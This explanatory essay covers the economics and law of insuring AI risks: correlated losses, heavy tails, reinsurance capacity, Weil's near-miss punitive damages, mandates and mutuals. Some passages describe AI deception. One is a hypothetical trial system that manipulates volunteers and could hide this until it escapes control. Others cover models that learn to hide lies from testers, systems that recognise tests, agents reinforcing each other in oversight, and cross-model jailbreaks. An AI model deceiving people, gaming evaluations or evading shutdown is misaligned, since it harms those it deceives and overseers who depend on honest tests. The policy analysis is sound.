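When one fault can trigger every policy, each customer pays $89,000 for cover that pays out $10,000 on average. Many customers would rather go uninsured.

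Selling more policies doesn't help much when losses are correlated. If claims are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy falls from about $1,000 with 10,000 policies to about $100 with a million. If the correlation between claims is 0.05, it is about $22,000 in both cases.

CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental problem and expects the other problems to become easier to fix once insurers can see what their customers do. That is probably true of everyday mistakes. But the insurer in this example knows every probability exactly and still needs $10 billion if one fault can trigger all its policies. Better information would help mainly by letting it choose customers who depend on different systems.

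Even a correlation of 0.001 would more than triple the standard deviation, from $10 million to $33 million, and the insurer would find such a weak link very hard to detect in its claims. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) discusses these "micro-correlations" together with fat tails and tail dependence, in which losses coincide mainly in extreme events. Two banks' chatbots that share a model might make unrelated mistakes for years, during which an insurer would find almost no correlation between their losses, and then both fail on the day the model does.

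### Capital for one very large policy

A single large policy can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer wants a policy with a $1 billion limit and has a 0.5% chance each year of an accident that uses up all of it. The expected loss is $5 million a year. But if the insurer can't spread the risk, it has to hold the full $1 billion, which adds $80 million a year at an 8% cost of capital. The premium is then at least $85 million, or 8.5% of the limit, which is within the 6–10% that Trout expects insurers to charge a frontier developer.

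If the insurer can invest the capital in safe bonds that pay 4%, it would earn back half of the $80 million. The premium would still be $45 million, nine times the expected loss.

Diversification would make far more difference. If the insurer had a thousand such customers with independent accidents, it would need about $12 billion to cover a one-in-200-year loss. That is $7 million per customer above expected claims, which at 8% would add less than $600,000 to each premium. Reinsurers diversify in a similar way by covering both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, since neither causes the other. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so no insurer could have a thousand such customers.

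Natural disasters give some evidence that capital is expensive even when reinsurers can spread the risk. In *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, Kenneth Froot found that premiums for catastrophe reinsurance were high relative to expected losses, especially after a disaster. Most insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, although in theory they should value that coverage most. Froot considered eight explanations and found restrictions on the supply of capital the most convincing. If capital is scarce for hurricanes, which insurers have studied for decades, it will probably be scarcer for AI.

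Customers may also doubt that their insurer could pay. Suppose an insurer with no outside capital charges 10,000 customers $10,000 each, and one fault triggers every policy. The insurer then has $100 million to pay $10 billion of claims, or one cent for each dollar. A sensible customer might prefer a more expensive policy from an insurer with larger reserves. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) models a market in which demand can rise with the price when prices are low. That market can fail, and the failure is stable, so a small change wouldn't revive it.

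### Losses without a useful average

Some losses are so uneven that insurers struggle to pool them even when they are independent. Statisticians often describe such losses with the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^α

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and α (alpha) determines how quickly larger losses become rare. Losses above $1 billion are a hundred times rarer than losses above $100 million if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1.

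The average loss is α*m* / (α − 1) when α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is finite only when α is greater than 2. The table assumes a smallest loss of $1 million and a policy limit of $100 million, and ignores the retention.

| α | Average loss | Variance | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Average paid by insurer | Average left uncovered |
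|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | Finite | 1 in 1 billion | $1.5 million | $50 |
| 1.5 | $3 million | Infinite | 1 in 32,000 | $2.8 million | $200,000 |
| 1.1 | $11 million | Infinite | 1 in 2,000 | $4.7 million | $6.3 million |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | $5.6 million | Infinite |

The average loss can be infinite even though every single loss is finite. If α is 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they contribute another $2.3 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit.

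Infinite variance also weakens pooling. Pooling 10,000 independent losses would reduce the spread of their average by 99% if their variance were finite, but reduces it by a little more than half if α is 1.1. Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses. When α is 1.1, the average loss is $11 million but half of all losses are below $1.9 million, so an insurer could pay many claims before it had to cover one of the disasters that account for most of the cost.

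Real losses are finite because the world has only so much to lose. But if α is 1, the average loss depends on the largest possible loss, and rises by $2.3 million each time that maximum grows tenfold. An insurer that doesn't know whether the worst AI accident would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion therefore can't calculate the average.

A policy limit solves this problem for the insurer, which pays a finite amount on average whatever α is. The rest of the loss stays with the developer, or with the victims if the developer can't pay. Raising the limit reduces this uncovered loss slowly. If α is 1.1, raising it from $100 million to $1 billion reduces the average uncovered loss only from $6.3 million to $5 million.

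The limit also weakens the insurer's interest in safety. An insurer that pays at most $100 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $200 million or $200 billion. It has a reason to pay for precautions that make such accidents rarer, but not for an emergency switch that would stop a $200 million accident from becoming a $200 billion one.

Trout and colleagues think AI losses could become this uneven, because the worst incidents are becoming more expensive and future models may have more dangerous abilities. The known cases are too few and too varied to estimate α. Even so, insurers are already wary of high limits because of tail risk and legal uncertainty, according to Eling, Jia and Wang in *Insights*.

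### Why insurers might refuse a risk they could share

Insurers might together have enough money to cover a risk and still leave it uninsured. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) shows how this can happen when losses have heavy tails and an insurer can lose no more than its own capital.

As a simplified example, suppose ten insurers each have $1 billion of capital and each cover a different developer, which has a 1% chance each year of a $20 billion accident. Each insurer then has a 1% chance of going bankrupt each year. If the insurers instead share the ten policies equally, an accident at any one developer costs each insurer $2 billion and bankrupts all ten. The chance of this is nearly 10% a year.

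If a hundred insurers share a hundred policies, an accident costs each insurer $200 million. They can survive five accidents in one year, and the chance of six or more is about 0.05%. Every insurer would be safer in a pool of a hundred than on its own, but none would want to be among the first ten to join. If they also think the policies are too risky to cover alone, they may not offer insurance at all.

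If a lone insurer's customer causes a $20 billion accident, bankruptcy limits the insurer's loss to $1 billion, and the other $19 billion goes unpaid. Joining a small pool exposes the insurer's capital to other developers' accidents as well, and the pool has too few members to make those accidents affordable. Ibragimov and colleagues therefore see a possible role for a central agency that coordinates insurers.

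Coordination works in this example only because the accidents are independent. If one flaw caused all hundred accidents, the bill would be $2 trillion, but the insurers would have only $100 billion between them.

### How AI losses could arrive together

Ten thousand bank clerks make different mistakes on different days. If the banks replace them with agents that run on the same model, a fault in the model can produce the same mistake at every bank. Trout and colleagues point out that a provider can update its model everywhere at once, which nobody can do with human employees' minds.

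OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable. Many users found that the model had become sycophantic and reinforced people's delusions, and OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. One company's decision can quickly reach many users, but the company can also undo a mistake quickly once people notice it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 80% of the market for models, but that is only a rough guide to how many of an insurer's customers one fault could reach. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depends on these three companies, and one insurer's customers may be more or less concentrated than the market.

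Many agents also share other suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on, so an agent that uses Anthropic's model and one that uses OpenAI's could stop working in the same outage. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent built with Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce.

Some weaknesses could affect all providers. Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks that work on many models, and hidden instructions that spread from one agent to the next. An insurer that divided its customers among three model providers would still be exposed to these attacks. Trout and colleagues say the attacks have so far been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

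Agents can also fail because of how they interact. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. But they then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed this. On a larger scale, trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another's trades. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study failures among groups of AI agents full-time.

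A court ruling can create correlated losses without any technical fault. Suppose an appeal court rules for the first time that developers must pay for harm caused by a chatbot's medical advice. Other people with similar injuries may then sue, including some whose claims fall under policies priced before the ruling. Insuring customers who use different model providers doesn't protect an insurer from this, although selling policies in several countries might. According to Trout and colleagues, American liability insurers came close to collapse in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine changed unexpectedly.

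Losses may be less correlated than the market shares suggest. Each provider offers several kinds of model, which fail in different ways. Most companies that build agents keep a backup model from another provider. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to harm people than asbestos did.

Backups work best against outages, because outages are obvious. They help much less when the model keeps running but gives plausible, wrong answers, since the company has no reason to switch until someone notices the errors. Trout and colleagues say agents often fail silently in this way. A large outage could also send so many customers to the backup provider that its service fails too.

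### What a shared failure might cost

In the earlier pricing example, a start-up that sells banks a customer-service agent pays $200,000 a year for $10 million of cover. If its insurer has 500 similar customers, it collects $100 million a year. If a flawed model update then leads a fifth of them to claim their full $10 million, the insurer owes $1 billion, or ten years of premiums. The insurer added 10% to the expected loss for accumulation risk. That would be far too little if such an event had even a 1% chance each year, because the event alone would add $10 million to the insurer's expected annual claims and require much more capital.

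Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, as quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. His remark explains the insurers' caution but includes no estimate of how large or likely those losses would be.

Trout and colleagues suggest that a much larger AI catastrophe, with about $100 billion of direct damage, could reduce American economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. In this scenario insurers suddenly withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, governments react harshly and investors pull out. This is a rough illustration, and they give no probability for it. The total also combines the damage with the slowdown that follows, and most of the slowdown's cost would not lead to valid insurance claims.

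A slowdown could still hurt insurers through their investments. They invest their premiums in the wider economy, so an AI disaster that caused a market crash would reduce the value of those assets just as the claims arrived. An insurer that modelled only its policies would miss this risk.

Scenarios would be more useful if they estimated how likely each event is and how much of the loss insurers would bear. Trout and colleagues ask risk modellers to calculate probable maximum losses, including those expected once in 100 or 250 years, as Lloyd's and Cambridge researchers have done for cyberattacks. A British House of Commons committee has also called for work on AI scenarios. An insurer could use the results to decide how many customers using the same model it can afford to cover, or how much reinsurance to buy.

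For now, insurers mostly control accumulation risk by keeping coverage limits low and excluding large failures at model providers. This protects the insurer but also reduces its incentive to prevent a shared failure. If a start-up's policy excludes losses from a failure at OpenAI, the insurer has little financial reason to ask whether the start-up has a backup model or whether its staff would notice if the main model went wrong.

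## Which AI catastrophes private insurers cannot cover

Insurers could plausibly pay for some AI catastrophes, such as a faulty update that makes five hundred banks' chatbots give bad advice, but not for others, such as an engineered virus that kills a million people. The table sorts six kinds of disaster by the questions an insurer would ask. The sizes are rough guesses based on similar events and published scenarios, because no AI accident has yet come close to most of them.

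| Disaster | Possible loss | Many policies at once? | Can anyone estimate the probability? | Who would be liable? | Could victims collect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread model fault | Up to tens of billions of dollars | Yes, among one provider's customers | Partly, from tests and past outages | The developer or deployers | Mostly, if limits are high enough |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Billions to hundreds of billions | Yes | Poorly, because attackers adapt | The attacker, perhaps the developer | In part, unless a war exclusion applies |
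| Infrastructure collapse | Hundreds of billions to over $1 trillion | Yes, in many kinds of insurance | Only through scenarios | Depends on the cause | A small share |
| Pandemic caused by misuse | Over $10 trillion in the US alone | Yes, worldwide | Not reliably | The attacker, perhaps the developer | A tiny share |
| Loss of control over an AI system | From a minor break-in to extinction | Depends how far it spreads | Not for severe cases | Probably the developer | Only after a smaller incident |
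| Human extinction | Everything | Yes | Experts disagree widely | Nobody would be left to sue | No |

### From a faulty model to extinction

The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 is the best guide to what a widespread model fault might cost. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion. Insurers could have afforded to pay all of it, but Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10–20% because policies had high retentions and low limits.

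*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that the only new obstacle to insurance is dependence on a few model providers. It treats other hard cases as more familiar. For example, a company that lies to investors about its AI falls under the old rule against insuring intentional acts. But the paper takes its threats mostly from computer-security catalogues, so we can learn little from it about pandemics.

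An AI-enabled cyberattack is harder to insure than an accidental fault because someone is trying to cause the damage. In November 2025, Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude against dozens of targets, with the model carrying out 80–90% of the tactical work without human help, according to Trout and colleagues. Defenders also gain from these abilities. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Mythos model and released 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Insurers can't use past claims to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

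*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, gives the best-known estimate of the cost of infrastructure collapse. In its scenario, hackers damage generators and cut off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. The American economy loses from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, while insurers pay between $21 billion and $71 billion. Most of the cost therefore falls on people and businesses without suitable cover. If an electricity company's own AI system caused the blackout instead of hackers, victims would have a company to sue.

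A pandemic would cause far larger losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct, health-related losses in the United States alone. If a terrorist made a virus with an AI system's help, the terrorist couldn't pay for the damage, and it is unclear whether the system's developer would be liable.

Loss of control could begin with a small incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but both companies survived and everyone knew whose agents they were. A severe case would involve a system that nobody could shut down. Insurers have no record of such cases, and they can't rely on any test that the system might recognize as one.

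Private insurers cannot cover extinction, the most extreme case, because there would be no victims left to compensate, no insurer to pay them and no court to enforce a claim. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so they couldn't cover it either. Nor would a financial penalty for causing extinction deter a developer, who wouldn't expect to be around to pay it.

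### Can private insurers bear tens of billions?

Global reinsurance capital reached a record $800 billion in mid-2026, according to the broker Aon (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). That includes $144.5 billion of alternative capital, which comes from investors outside the industry, such as pension funds. The broker Gallagher Re gave a lower total of $648 billion for the end of 2025 (ProgramBusiness, 2026, *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports*), and the rating agency AM Best projected $705 billion (Intelligent Insurer, *Reinsurance capital set to hit record $705bn*).

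Even by Aon's count, a pandemic that cost the United States $10 trillion would exceed reinsurers' total capital more than twelve times over. Ordinary insurers have capital too, but not nearly enough to cover the rest. Reinsurers also need their money for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they cover, so they could risk only a fraction of it on AI. If they were willing to lose a hypothetical 5% of their capital on one AI disaster, they could pay $40 billion.

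That is close to the limit suggested by Trout and colleagues, who say that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They give no calculation for this, and their threshold for societal-scale losses varies from $50 billion in one place to "on the order of hundreds of billions" in another.

It is also unclear whether their $50 billion boundary for a societal-scale disaster refers to the total damage or only to what insurers would pay. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $150 billion, of which they count $42 billion as property damage and $14 billion as loss of life. They attribute most of the rest to fear changing how people spent their money. The total is three times the boundary, yet private insurers paid their $32.5 billion share. A disaster can therefore be societal-scale even when private insurers can afford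 the insured part.

Private insurers survived Hurricane Katrina, which cost them more than $60 billion in today's money. But they collect premiums for storm damage from millions of households and have modelled hurricanes for decades. A $30 billion AI loss would use up nearly two years of global cyber insurance premiums.

The industry probably has enough money to cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but insurers are not yet willing to risk that much on AI. Specialist AI policies pay at most about $50 million per customer, so 600 customers would have to claim the full amount to produce a $30 billion loss. Insurers could reach that figure sooner, without having chosen to, through "silent cover", in which ordinary policies cover AI losses because they don't exclude them.

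In an interview with Filan (2024), *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor who wants developers to face more liability, says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. Filan calculates that, at that value, a company could insure itself against killing 1,000 people but not 10,000.

### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

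People call a risk uninsurable when insurers cannot price it, when no pool of capital is large enough to pay for the losses, or when law or contract forbids covering it. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

Loss of control is the clearest example of a risk with no agreed price. If a developer wants a $1 billion policy, and experts put the annual chance of a claim for the full amount between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50, the expected annual loss is between $10,000 and $20 million. A cautious insurer would base the premium on the high estimate, and a developer that believes the low estimate would refuse to pay it. Better evidence about the risk could help them agree on a premium.

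Better evidence about the risk would not make an AI-enabled pandemic insurable. If everybody agreed that such a pandemic had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. The largest technology companies could together afford a premium of that size, but no insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim.

Insurers can price other losses and afford to pay them, but a rule prevents coverage. Leung and colleagues suggest asking which obstacle to insurance any proposed reform would remove. For instance, giving insurers more capital won't help a company whose policy excludes war.

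#### War

Insurers have long excluded war because it can destroy thousands of insured buildings at once. Cyberattacks made the exclusion harder to apply. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Some of its insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack a hostile act by a state. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

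Lloyd's had meanwhile told the insurers in its market to write clearer exclusions. Since March 2023, their standalone cyber policies have had to exclude at least state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. That exclusion probably would not apply to ordinary espionage, even if an AI system carried out most of it, but it probably would apply to an attack that shut down a national power grid. The policies may therefore not cover the most damaging attacks.

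An insurer also has to show who was responsible. That could take months if a foreign government used a stolen copy of an American company's model, and businesses might go bankrupt before anyone knew whether their insurers had to pay.

#### Intentional harm

Liability policies normally exclude intended harm, and a California statute forbids insurers from covering a customer's wilful acts. Otherwise someone could buy a policy, burn down a competitor's warehouse and have the insurer pay for the damage.

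A terrorist can't insure himself against the cost of his attack, but a developer whose model he misused can still be covered, because the developer didn't intend to kill anyone. Coverage is less certain for a developer that knew of the danger. American general liability policies commonly exclude injury that the policyholder "expected or intended". A company that releases a model despite a 1% chance of disaster doesn't expect the disaster in the usual sense, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. An insurer would have a stronger argument for applying it if the company's own tests had shown that the model gave working instructions for a weapon to almost anyone who asked.

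#### Punitive damages

Courts award compensatory damages to make up for a victim's loss, and sometimes add punitive damages to punish the defendant and discourage others. California and New York generally forbid insurers from paying punitive damages, on the grounds that a wrongdoer isn't punished if an insurer pays. Other American states allow it. Where insurers can't pay punitive damages, a developer has to pay them from its own assets, and its insurer has no financial reason to prevent the conduct that leads to them.

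### Why insurers can't reach the criminals

A car insurer can influence the driver because the driver is its customer. When someone misuses an AI model, the insurer's customer is the developer. The person who decides to do harm pays no premium and doesn't care if the developer's premium goes up.

Insurance can encourage some third parties to do harm, such as ransomware gangs that expect an insurer to pay the ransom. Economists call this third-party moral hazard, and it is one reason Trout and colleagues conclude that insurance can't replace law enforcement. This hazard matters less with a terrorist who wants to start a pandemic, because he isn't after the insurance money, but the insurer still has no way to influence him.

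The insurer can make the developer harder to exploit, for example by requiring it to watch for suspicious accounts or protect its model's weights. Some criminals will then use other models instead. If better safeguards turn away ten attackers and seven of them succeed with another company's model, the insurer avoids ten attacks but society avoids only three. An insurer that covered both companies would still be exposed to those seven attacks, so it would press both companies to improve. It could do little about attackers who switched to a freely downloadable model, because they can remove its safeguards.

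### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages to make AI developers pay for risking catastrophes, such as a pandemic or extinction, that no court could make them pay for afterward. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would charge the developer for both the harm and the catastrophe it risked.

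Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some fall seriously ill and sue. A court can put a price on their injuries, but the case also reveals that the developer released a system willing to deceive people to reach its goal. A more patient system might have hidden this willingness until it could escape human control.

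Suppose releasing the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $100 million. If there was also a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss like the clinical trial, the court would add $1 billion to the damages for the near miss. Before the release, the developer's expected extra damages would be a tenth of $1 billion, or $100 million, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe. The developer would then have a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the danger.

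The required award is small enough to insure or pay only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In the example there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, the chance of a near miss would be 1 in 1,000 and the court would have to award $100 billion, more than any insurer would cover or most developers could pay. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but probably can't deal with the most extreme risks if there are only ten.

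Even under generous assumptions, the awards could not reflect the full loss from human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Weil assumed in his paper that losses of up to $1 trillion were insurable. At that limit, with 1,000 warning shots, the awards could reflect at most $1 quadrillion, about an eightieth of the loss. With the $10 billion limit he gave Filan, they could reflect one part in 8,000. Still, even a small fraction of such a large loss might be enough to make a developer take a cheap precaution.

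### Objections to the proposal

#### The law

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct, and a developer might have been neither malicious nor reckless. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be acceptable. If the clinical trial patients won $50 million in compensation, the extra $1 billion would be twenty times that. Trout objects that Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional.

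Weil largely agrees that judges won't make this change. He told Filan that economists had made a persuasive case for a similar reform decades earlier, but courts hadn't adopted it. He puts more hope in state legislatures, which could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. A statute would also give developers advance notice, which might meet part of the constitutional objection.

#### Proof and estimation

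Victims would first have to win their case. Weil thinks they would often lose under negligence law because they would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe. He therefore wants strict liability for training and releasing the most dangerous systems. Under that rule, victims would still have to prove that the system caused their injury.

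The jury would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Trout expects such estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely. Weil replies that experts for each side would testify, and that the jury would have to decide how large a risk the developer should have seen when it released this particular system, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity. He adds that mistakes do little harm if juries are as likely to guess too high as too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

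This reply is weaker when awards are large. If half of juries award $100 million and half award $1.9 billion, the average is the correct $1 billion. A developer with only $1 billion to lose can't pay the higher award in full, so it expects to pay an average of $550 million. Overestimates then no longer make up for underestimates, and the developer takes too little care.

Trout also doubts that developers could tell from such awards which risks to reduce, and he suspects they would see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety.

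#### Insurance

The proposal works only if someone can pay the award. A start-up that owed $1 billion would go bankrupt. Insurance could cover the award, but only in states that let insurers pay punitive damages. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether doing so would benefit society.

Weil wants to combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. At a talk in February 2026, he proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). He also told Filan that courts should begin with a low estimate of what is insurable. A developer that could buy $100 billion of cover would owe ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would reflect only the risk of larger harms. Legislators would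 still have to let insurers pay punitive damages, which would give an insurer a reason to ask about catastrophic risks that its policy could never fully cover.

#### Missing or misleading warnings

Some disasters, such as an engineered virus that works the first time, may come without a near miss. Weil says developers need only expect that a near miss is likely, so the proposal could work without anyone ever paying. But he told Filan he didn't know how common near misses would be, and that other policies would be needed where they were unlikely.

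Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. The maker of the clinical trial system could block the particular lies that led to the lawsuit without changing the system's tendency to deceive. In an online discussion, Weil called this a potential problem and proposed that courts award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. This is a sensible rule, but a jury would have to judge how a technical fix would affect a disaster that has never happened.

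### Does insuring smaller losses reduce the risk of extinction?

Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against extinction, but they suggest that covering risks correlated with it may help to control it. Insuring those smaller risks helps only if they share a cause with extinction risk and the same precaution reduces both. More capable models, for example, might cause both more copyright claims and a higher risk of extinction, but a filter that stops a model from copying novels doesn't help keep it under human control.

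Some precautions that reduce ordinary claims might also help prevent a catastrophe. After the Hugging Face attack, an insurer might require a developer to isolate its agents during tests and to have a reliable way of shutting them down. Both measures would reduce ordinary claims for break-ins and might also contain a system trying to escape permanently. Strict limits on who can copy a model's weights would make theft harder and could also stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

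Other precautions could increase the risk. If a developer trains a model until testers no longer catch it lying, the model may have become honest or better at hiding its lies. Claims would fall in either case, so the insurer might lower the premium for a model that had become more dangerous.

Even when a precaution reduces both insured losses and the risk of extinction, insurers may require too little of it. Suppose basic isolation of an AI system costs $10 million a year and prevents $15 million of insured losses, while isolation strong enough to hold a far more capable system costs another $50 million and prevents only $2 million more. An insurer would require only the basic version, however much the stronger one reduced the chance of extinction, because that benefit would not reduce the claims it pays.

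## Mandates, mutuals, catastrophe bonds and state backstops

Insurers have little reason to prevent losses above their policy limits, and AI developers have little reason to buy higher limits. A government could require developers to buy more insurance. Developers could also insure one another through a mutual, or sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. For the largest losses, a government could provide a backstop by committing to pay what private insurers can't.

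These arrangements differ in who pays after an accident and who inspects the developer beforehand. The last two rows of the table describe existing American schemes.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who pays next | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, up to its retention | An outside insurer, up to the limit | The insurer |
| Pure captive | The developer | The developer's own subsidiary | Nobody outside the company |
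| Mutual | The developer at fault | All the members, through the mutual | Engineers who work for the mutual |
| Catastrophe bond | The developer | Investors, up to the value of the bond | Independent assessors, if the bond requires them |
| Nuclear accidents | A group of private insurers | Every reactor operator | The insurers, the industry and the regulator |
| Terrorism | The insurer | Mostly the federal government | The insurer, if anyone |

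### Broad and narrow mandates

A law could require many companies to carry a little insurance or a few companies to carry a lot. Trout prefers the second.

In Trout's broad version, many developers and deployers would need liability cover of about $100 million each. Policies could exclude many kinds of loss, and any insurer could sell them. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business. Most would set a rough price and adjust it as claims arrived, and they would spend little on investigating any one customer. If the law allowed it, they would almost certainly exclude losses from biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

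A broad mandate would still force insurers to state clearly which AI losses they covered, and victims of ordinary mistakes would be more likely to collect. But Trout thinks it would do little to prevent harm, even though it could bring new customers to his employer, AIUC.

His narrow version would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and insurers couldn't exclude the worst ones. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating, so that it couldn't win customers by promising more than it could pay. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few customers would have to study the risk in advance rather than learn from claims, because the first claim might ruin it.

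Trout would also bar pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them. Suppose a developer buys its $2 billion policy from its own captive for $160 million a year. The premium moves from one part of the developer to another, and the developer still bears the whole loss after an accident. This avoids moral hazard, but no outsider has examined the developer or questioned its optimism.

Captives could also hurt smaller developers. If the richest companies insured themselves, Trout argues, the others would struggle to find an insurer and might have to stop competing.

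Trout expects few insurers to offer more than about $500 million of coverage under the narrow policy. A law requiring $2 billion might therefore halt frontier development, which he calls a "pyrrhic victory". He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the government makes insurers share a risk that none of them wants alone. It would probably charge more than a mutual, which returns any surplus to its members, so developers would have a reason to form the mutual.

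A mandate might also lead insurers to lobby against stronger liability laws, since every new kind of lawsuit would cost them money. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of influence by insurers. He also acknowledges that effective private inspectors could slow the growth of the government's own expertise.

### Insurers or licensed verifiers?

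CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. The American bills and laws it discusses rely on audits instead.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that members of Congress released in June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year and undergo checks every six months. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, also requires audits. Illinois and New York already require frontier developers to be audited, but neither state licenses the auditors. Connecticut's voluntary certification scheme will start in July 2027.

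Supporters call a licensed auditor of this kind an independent verification organisation, or verifier. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophic cyberattacks, and verifiers work out how to test for them. The non-profit Fathom helped develop the idea and paid for the CSIS report that recommends it.

Weil argues in AI Frontiers that verifiers would repeat the mistakes credit-rating agencies made before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could choose which agency rated the risky securities they issued, so agencies had a reason to give generous ratings. He would require developers to buy insurance instead, and says an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect its audits to insurance.

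Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and fails to notice that the chance of a $2 billion accident is 1% a year instead of 0.2%. The mistake costs the verifier nothing unless there is an accident or the government finds out. An insurer that makes the same mistake on a policy with a $2 billion limit undercharges by $16 million a year on average, so it has a much better reason to pay for a thorough inspection.

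CSIS replies that verifiers, unlike the rating agencies, would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio schemes forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but they don't fully answer Weil. A strict verifier still loses customers, even if its staff own no shares in them. The government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence only if it can recognise a lenient audit, and it wants verifiers partly because it lacks that expertise.

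CSIS's better argument is that insurers and verifiers can work together. An insurer could use a verifier's report and still have its own money at risk. Weil agrees that an insurer could hire an outside evaluator, and disagrees with CSIS mainly about whether the evaluator should answer to the developer or to the insurer.

In Weil's version, a policy would cover the developer as a whole for a year. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model's weights, would trigger a fresh assessment, but small updates wouldn't. This is a workable compromise, although a developer might describe a large change as a small one.

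An insurer has no advantage over a verifier for losses far above its limit. Weil accepts this and says the law should also make insurers publish their risk assessments and pay damages for false ones. He would keep public oversight of extreme risks too.

### A mutual for frontier developers

If five frontier developers each needed $2 billion of cover, they could form a mutual and pay premiums into a common fund. When one caused an accident, it would pay its retention and the mutual would pay the rest, up to the limit. The members would then refill the fund. Engineers on loan from the members could inspect each developer, much as nuclear operators inspect one another. Trout and colleagues want traditional insurers to contribute expertise, but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

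Even five developers can greatly reduce the capital they need by forming a mutual. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of a $2 billion accident, and the accidents are independent. To cover a one-in-200-year loss on its own, each would have to hold $2 billion, for a total of $10 billion. The chance of two or more accidents in the same year is only about 0.1%, so the mutual could meet the same standard with $2 billion.

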